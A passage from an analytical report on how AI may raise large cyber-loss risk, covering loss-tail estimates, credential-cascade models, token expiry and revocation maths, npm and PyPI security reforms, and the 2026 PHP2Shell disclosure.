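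Finally, defenders use AI too. Murray and colleagues left this out because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Anterola and colleagues tested how much defensive AI could matter. About 73% of the added harm they estimated came from mass phishing and other low-skill crime, where they judge defensive AI to be most advanced.

| Share of the added low-skill crime that defensive AI prevents | Added harm per year |
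|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| All | $18.3 billion |

Defence could therefore cancel most of the increase in the average. It would do less to limit the worst case, because the losses it prevents are mostly small and the remaining $18 billion comes from the more skilled attackers. But if low-skill crime supplies the credentials for larger attacks, stopping it would also prevent cascades. Protection will also be uneven. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues expect poorer countries to run the same software as rich ones but patch it more slowly and have less access to the best defensive tools.

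### From base rate to adjusted range

Readers can combine these pieces to estimate how often a single cyber event will cost more than $100 billion. The table's base rates come from the loss records, but the adjustments are illustrative judgements that they should replace as better evidence appears.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Base rate | One in 280 years | One in 76 years | One in 56 years |
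| 2. More attacks | × 1.14 | × 1.4 | × 2 |
| 3. Heavier tail | No change | Exponent falls by 0.05 (× 1.4) | Exponent falls by 0.1 (× 2) |
| 4. Share of the increase that defence cancels | Half | A quarter | None |
| Result | One in 260 years | One in 44 years | One in 14 years |

The result ranges from about 0.4% to 7% a year. Uncertainty in the base rate widens that range by a factor of five, and uncertainty in the three AI steps together widens it by a factor of just under four. Better loss records would therefore narrow the range at least as much as better tests of AI.

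Step 1 uses the exponents fitted to Johansmeyer's list since 2013 for the low figure and since 2005 for the high one. The middle figure comes from Henderson and colleagues, whose best exponent implies a $200 billion event about every 127 years. Losses half that size are 1.67 times as common, or about one every 76 years. Starting Johansmeyer's list in 1998 would give one every 13 years, but the early cost estimates are too doubtful to use. A public record of every event above $100 million, with each cascade counted once, would do the most to narrow the range in this step. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) notes that companies and academics still mostly estimate the likelihood of such events in words rather than numbers.

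Step 2's low figure is the 14% from Anterola and colleagues. The high figure matches the same framework paper's finding that malicious attacks have nearly doubled since before the pandemic, although much of that growth came before AI agents. The quickest check would be for insurers to compare the number of claims before and after autumn 2026.

Step 3 is the hardest to estimate. Henderson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in size makes an event five to seven times as rare, which corresponds to exponents between 0.70 and 0.85. A change of 0.1 in the exponent would be hard to see within that range. Detecting it with reasonable confidence would take about 440 events before the change and 440 after, or some 15 years of data for each period at the rate Henderson and colleagues found them. Researchers would get an answer sooner by measuring what makes the tail heavier, such as the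 number of follow-on breaches per stolen credential and the share of attacks that reach a supplier. An analyst who counts each cascade as one event should include a rise in R in step 3 and leave it out of step 2.

Step 4 needs evidence from the same organisations over time on whether AI does more to speed up how quickly they find intruders and revoke credentials than how quickly thieves use those credentials.

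The ceiling comes last because it changes the result much only if it is low. With an exponent of 0.74, a ceiling of $1 trillion removes less than a fifth of the events above $100 billion, while a ceiling of $200 billion removes about 60%. A map of how many organisations depend on the same suppliers would help to set the ceiling. Central banks may be able to draw part of that map, since in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) asks them to find out which AI services financial firms use and depend on.

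## What stops a cascade?

R was probably well below 1 through 2025, even though owners left most leaked keys working for years. Good defence can't explain the low R, so other limits must have kept cascades small.

### Limits nobody planned

Much of what attackers steal gives them no further access. Often fewer than 1% of the passwords on a stolen list open an account at the site under attack, and the tokens taken from Cloudflare apparently opened nothing. Some stolen data went unused only because it took too long to read. AI weakens that limit, since an agent can read ten thousand support tickets for the price of a lunch, but it can't make an expired key work.

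Criminals also have limited time, like the gang in the earlier example that could act on only ten openings a day. AI weakens this limit more than the others, at least for breaking in. It has helped less with collecting the money, and the attacker behind React2Keys was still stockpiling credentials when researchers described the campaign.

Publicity prompts people to clean up, as it did when the Code Red worm returned, but most people who got Google's breach warnings kept the stolen password. It also helps attackers more than it used to, because an AI agent can start writing an exploit as soon as a patch comes out.

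Arrests are slow, and takedowns often don't last. Nikulin hacked LinkedIn in 2012 and went to prison in 2020. Police and Microsoft disrupted the Lumma infostealer in 2025, but in February 2026 it infected a Context.ai employee's computer, which led to the Vercel breach. AI probably makes law enforcement a little less effective, because one person with agents needs fewer partners who might make a mistake or talk to the police. But attackers who use a commercial model take a new risk, since its developer can read their prompts and ban them.

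### Secrets that expire

With passkeys, a thief can't use login data stolen from one site to get into others, because each site stores only a public key, which can't be used to log in. A second login step kept the 23andMe attacker out of every account that had one. But neither protection helps once a thief has a token, as in the Drift and Vercel breaches.

A service can bind a token to one device. The device signs requests with a secret key that it never sends out, so a copied token fails anywhere else. Malware on the device can still use the token. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers, the thieves would have had to run every theft from those servers, where Salesloft had a better chance of noticing.

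The third option is to make tokens expire quickly. Suppose a thief steals a token at a random point in its life, and that the delay before he uses it varies as in the race formula. The chance that he uses it in time is

1 − (1 − e^(−x))/x

where x is the token's lifetime divided by the thief's average delay.

| Thief's average delay | Token lasts 90 days | Token lasts 7 days | Token lasts 1 hour |
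|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 89% | 28% | 0.2% |
| 1 day | 99% | 86% | 2% |
| 1 hour | Over 99.9% | 99% | 37% |
| 1 minute | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 98% |

A seven-day limit on token lifetime works against thieves who wait longer than that to use stolen tokens. The Shai-Hulud worm appeared about three weeks after the Nx thefts, so if it started from tokens stolen there, a seven-day limit would have stopped it and a 90-day limit probably would not. Even a one-hour limit is too long to stop malware that uses a token within a minute. The poisoned Trivy ran inside build systems, where a short-lived credential is still fresh when the malware reads it.

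### Revocation that misses nothing

Owners who revoke quickly but miss some credentials leave a floor under R. Suppose they cancel a share c of stolen credentials at once and never cancel the rest. Then R = m(1 − c), where m is the number of follow-on breaches each breach would cause if nobody cancelled anything. R stays below 1 only if

c > 1 − 1/m

Epidemiologists use the same formula to calculate the share of people they must vaccinate to stop a disease. Owners need to cancel 17% of stolen credentials if m is 1.2, 50% if it is 2, and 80% if it is 5. In GitGuardian's sample of leaked secrets, owners had cancelled 36% after about four years. Even if they had cancelled that many on the first day, it would have been enough only for an m below about 1.6.

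Finding every credential is the hard part, and Trivy's developers and Context.ai each missed one. Cloudflare did better by searching its own stolen records.

Programs can also scan public code for text in the format of a key and alert the company that issued it, which can cancel the key without waiting for the owner. This has to happen fast, because attackers in Unit 42's test started using exposed keys within about five minutes. GitHub took ten and a half hours to begin hiding the files that the Nx malware had posted. Automatic cancelling can also disrupt a business, because a shop's payments may depend on the leaked key and the owner may not know which programs use it. This is probably one reason why so many leaked keys still work. Scanning also finds only the keys that thieves or careless programmers post in public.

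### Fewer onward routes

Narrow permissions limit what a stolen credential opens, and would probably have protected the company that lost control of its Amazon account after the Nx compromise. Separate networks limit how far a worm can spread, so a firm hit by something like NotPetya can lose one office instead of all of them. Both measures mostly take staff time, and they irritate people who can no longer reach something they need.

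The two-type example of ordinary companies and suppliers gives a rough idea of where such effort is worthwhile. We can start from the version in which AI has doubled the spread and halve one of its illustrative numbers at a time.

| What is halved | Average victims if the cascade starts at an ordinary company | If it starts at a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.5 | 132.5 |
| Spread between ordinary companies | 3.5 | 45 |
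| Spread from ordinary companies to suppliers | 2.9 | 38 |
| Spread from suppliers to ordinary companies | 3.0 | 20 |

Any of the three helps a great deal, because R is close to 1 in this example. Limiting what a breached supplier can reach is the most effective against the largest cascades.

One easy way to help stop a cascade is to wait before installing new versions of software. The registry had removed all the poisoned Nx packages within 12 hours, so a customer with a one-day delay would have installed none of them. Security firms could still find malware if every customer waited, because they usually find it by scanning new releases, though their scanners miss some.

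A delay also holds back security fixes. Organisations typically take weeks to fix an exploited flaw anyway, so one more day matters little unless attackers start exploiting the flaw on the day the patch is released. Companies therefore need an exception for urgent fixes, but an attacker who can publish a poisoned version can label it urgent.

### What the package registries changed

npm, the JavaScript library through which Shai-Hulud spread, belongs to GitHub. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) set out three ways to publish a package in future: by hand with a second login step, with a token that lasts seven days, or by trusted publishing. In trusted publishing, the build system stores no token at all and gets a temporary credential for each job, as GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) explains.

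The changes so far fall somewhat short of that plan.

| Date | Change at npm | What a thief can still do |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Trusted publishing becomes available | Hijack the build system itself |
| November 2025 | Tokens that can publish last at most 90 days and require a second login step by default | Use a fresh token whose owner switched off the second step |
| 9 December 2025 | All old-style "classic" tokens stop working | Steal one of the newer kind |
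| 22 May 2026 | Staged publishing, in which a person must approve each release | Attack packages whose maintainers have not turned it on |

GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) set the 90-day limit and also let owners turn off the second login step for automated systems. Socket, a security firm, called the end of classic tokens one of the most disruptive npm changes in recent memory and said the burden fell disproportionately on people who maintain dozens or hundreds of packages.

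Staged publishing is the strongest of these measures. The Hacker News' *npm Adds 2FA-Gated Publishing and Package Install Controls Against Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that new versions now wait in a queue until a maintainer passes a second login check. A stolen automation token can put a package in the queue but can't release it (Private DevOps, 2026). This closes a gap in trusted publishing, where an intruder who hijacks the build system can make it request a valid temporary credential. TeamPCP hijacked TanStack's release process in this kind of attack eleven days before staged publishing launched.

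GitHub stresses that maintainers choose whether to use staged publishing. Its other changes include a waiting period in Dependabot, its automatic software update tool, and a new version of npm that doesn't run packages' installation scripts by default.

Worms still spread after these reforms. ChainDrop infected at least 868 packages a year after the first Shai-Hulud outbreak, when every measure in the table was available. Optional protection had left plenty of packages for a worm to infect. The outbreak isn't a fair test of staged publishing, because nobody has reported how many of the 868 packages used it, and by then anyone could copy the worm's code.

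PyPI, the main library of Python packages, shows the same problem over a longer period. It introduced trusted publishing in April 2023, according to Petri's *GitHub Announces New Security Updates to Block NPM Supply Chain Attacks*. Almost three years later, attackers probably stole the release credentials for LiteLLM, a PyPI package, through Trivy.

### PHP2Shell

PHP is the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency patches for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in.

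Mass attacks on these flaws would have been parallel exploitation, but each server broken into could have become a seed breach. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. If attackers had broken into 1% of them and taken an average of 2.6 credentials from each, the React2Keys campaign's rate, they would have had about 130,000, well over twice that campaign's total.

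According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer paid by the foundation found the first signs of one flaw in 2024. Nobody then knew how to exploit it, and every possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking other people's add-ons. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, so work stalled and restarted for months. On 11 August 2026 Calif, a security firm auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported a working attack, and OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day. The developers then spent ten weeks preparing a fix, and gave it in confidence to large web hosts and software distributors before the public release.

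The flaws stayed secret until 20 October, two days before the planned release. Their catalogue numbers began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack. The next day Chainguard, a distributor that had received the fix early, shipped it to customers before the agreed time, so anyone could study it. PHP brought its release forward to 14:00 UTC on 21 October, about 23 hours after the leak began.

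Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified shipping the fix early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, so somebody knew of the flaws before the leak. But an attempt doesn't show that an attack worked, and the early release left every other PHP user waiting while attackers could examine the fix.

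Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. Britain's government ordered dozens of official sites down (McElroy, 2026, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*). The Wikimedia Foundation switched off several systems until it could patch them, and some readers lost access to parts of Wikipedia. Its status page listed the work as complete by 00:30 UTC on 22 October (EconoTimes, 2026, *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work*).

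The expected wave of PHP2Shell break-ins did not come. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 addresses that tried the flaws against its customers in five days. Half sent a single request, although the known attacks need several, and only 24 sent ten or more to the same machine. By 28 October, GreyNoise had recorded two successful break-ins, both on decoy servers it had left vulnerable on purpose (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026). Unit 42 linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell but withdrew the claim two days later, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. On 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

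Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, credits the outcome both to the confidential sharing of the fix and to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. CrowdSec's data suggests that luck mattered more in the first days. In the busiest phase, 405 addresses tried the flaws within five hours, and 72% of them had recently attacked React2Shell, the flaw behind React2Keys. Whoever controlled these machines clearly had the means and the will to attack, but they stopped after a few hours and never came back, presumably because nothing worked. By contrast, when React2Shell was new, the number of addresses attacking it grew 27-fold between the second day and the sixth.

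The secrecy still kept working attacks away from criminals for ten weeks and let the biggest hosts prepare, but many owners will not use the extra time. Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems may never get a patch, and at least 758,000 of the 5.1 million addresses, or 15%, run versions too old to receive one. Trail of Bits, a security firm, says it has an unreleased exploit that works on standard setups, so criminals may eventually build one too. React2Keys hit 19,000 victims in November 2026 through a flaw catalogued the year before, and PHP2Shell could also lead to a later wave of attacks.

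### AI on the defenders' side

AI tools did well at the first job, finding flaws. Their audits of PHP also showed that attackers could exploit a flaw that people had partly identified in 2024, and the developers then made fixing it their top priority.

They also created a lot of extra work. The PHP Foundation says the security team has published 15 flaws since 1 July and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but a person decides on each one and works on every patch. Whittaker notes that reports are rising while the number of contributors has stayed about the same.

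The same tools helped attackers much less in October. After a week in which, by one researcher's account, the whole industry spent its AI budgets on PHP2Shell, no reliable exploit was public. The auditors had weeks to work and the developers' cooperation, while most attackers had a leaked video and a patch. Such a head start seems to help defenders more than a better model would, though the next flaw may be easier to exploit.

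Installing patches is the slow step, and better flaw-finding makes it slower by adding to the backlog. Organisations were already clearing that backlog more slowly than the year before. Each new fix also helps an attacker's AI agent find the flaw. If half the affected machines will never get the patch, publishing it makes those machines less safe than they were when nobody knew about the flaw.

PHP shows why patching is slow. A browser updates itself, but a PHP fix passes through distributors and hosting companies before an administrator installs it. Barnes (2026) discusses this difference with one of PHP's security engineers in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patched package and whether it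 had installed. Even after installation, the old code keeps running until somebody restarts the server's processes. Sanabria, a security commentator, notes that PHP also runs inside routers, storage boxes and other equipment whose owners rarely think of it as software.

Agents could do much of this, since listing what a company runs, testing an update and checking that it took effect are clerical jobs. But an agent that can update every machine will install a bad update as fast as a good one. The CrowdStrike outage and the poisoned Trivy both reached their victims through automatic updates.

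Agents can also cancel stolen credentials faster than people can, but only after somebody notices the theft. Suppose an intruder stays hidden for 14 days (the recent median), the owner takes another day to cancel the stolen keys, and thieves take ten days on average to use one. By the race formula, thieves use 60% of the keys before they are cancelled. If an agent cancels the keys within an hour of discovery, that share falls only to 58%. If agents instead cut the time to discovery to one day, and cancellation still takes a day, it falls to 17%. But if thieves need only an hour on average to use a key, they use 98% of the keys even with this faster discovery.
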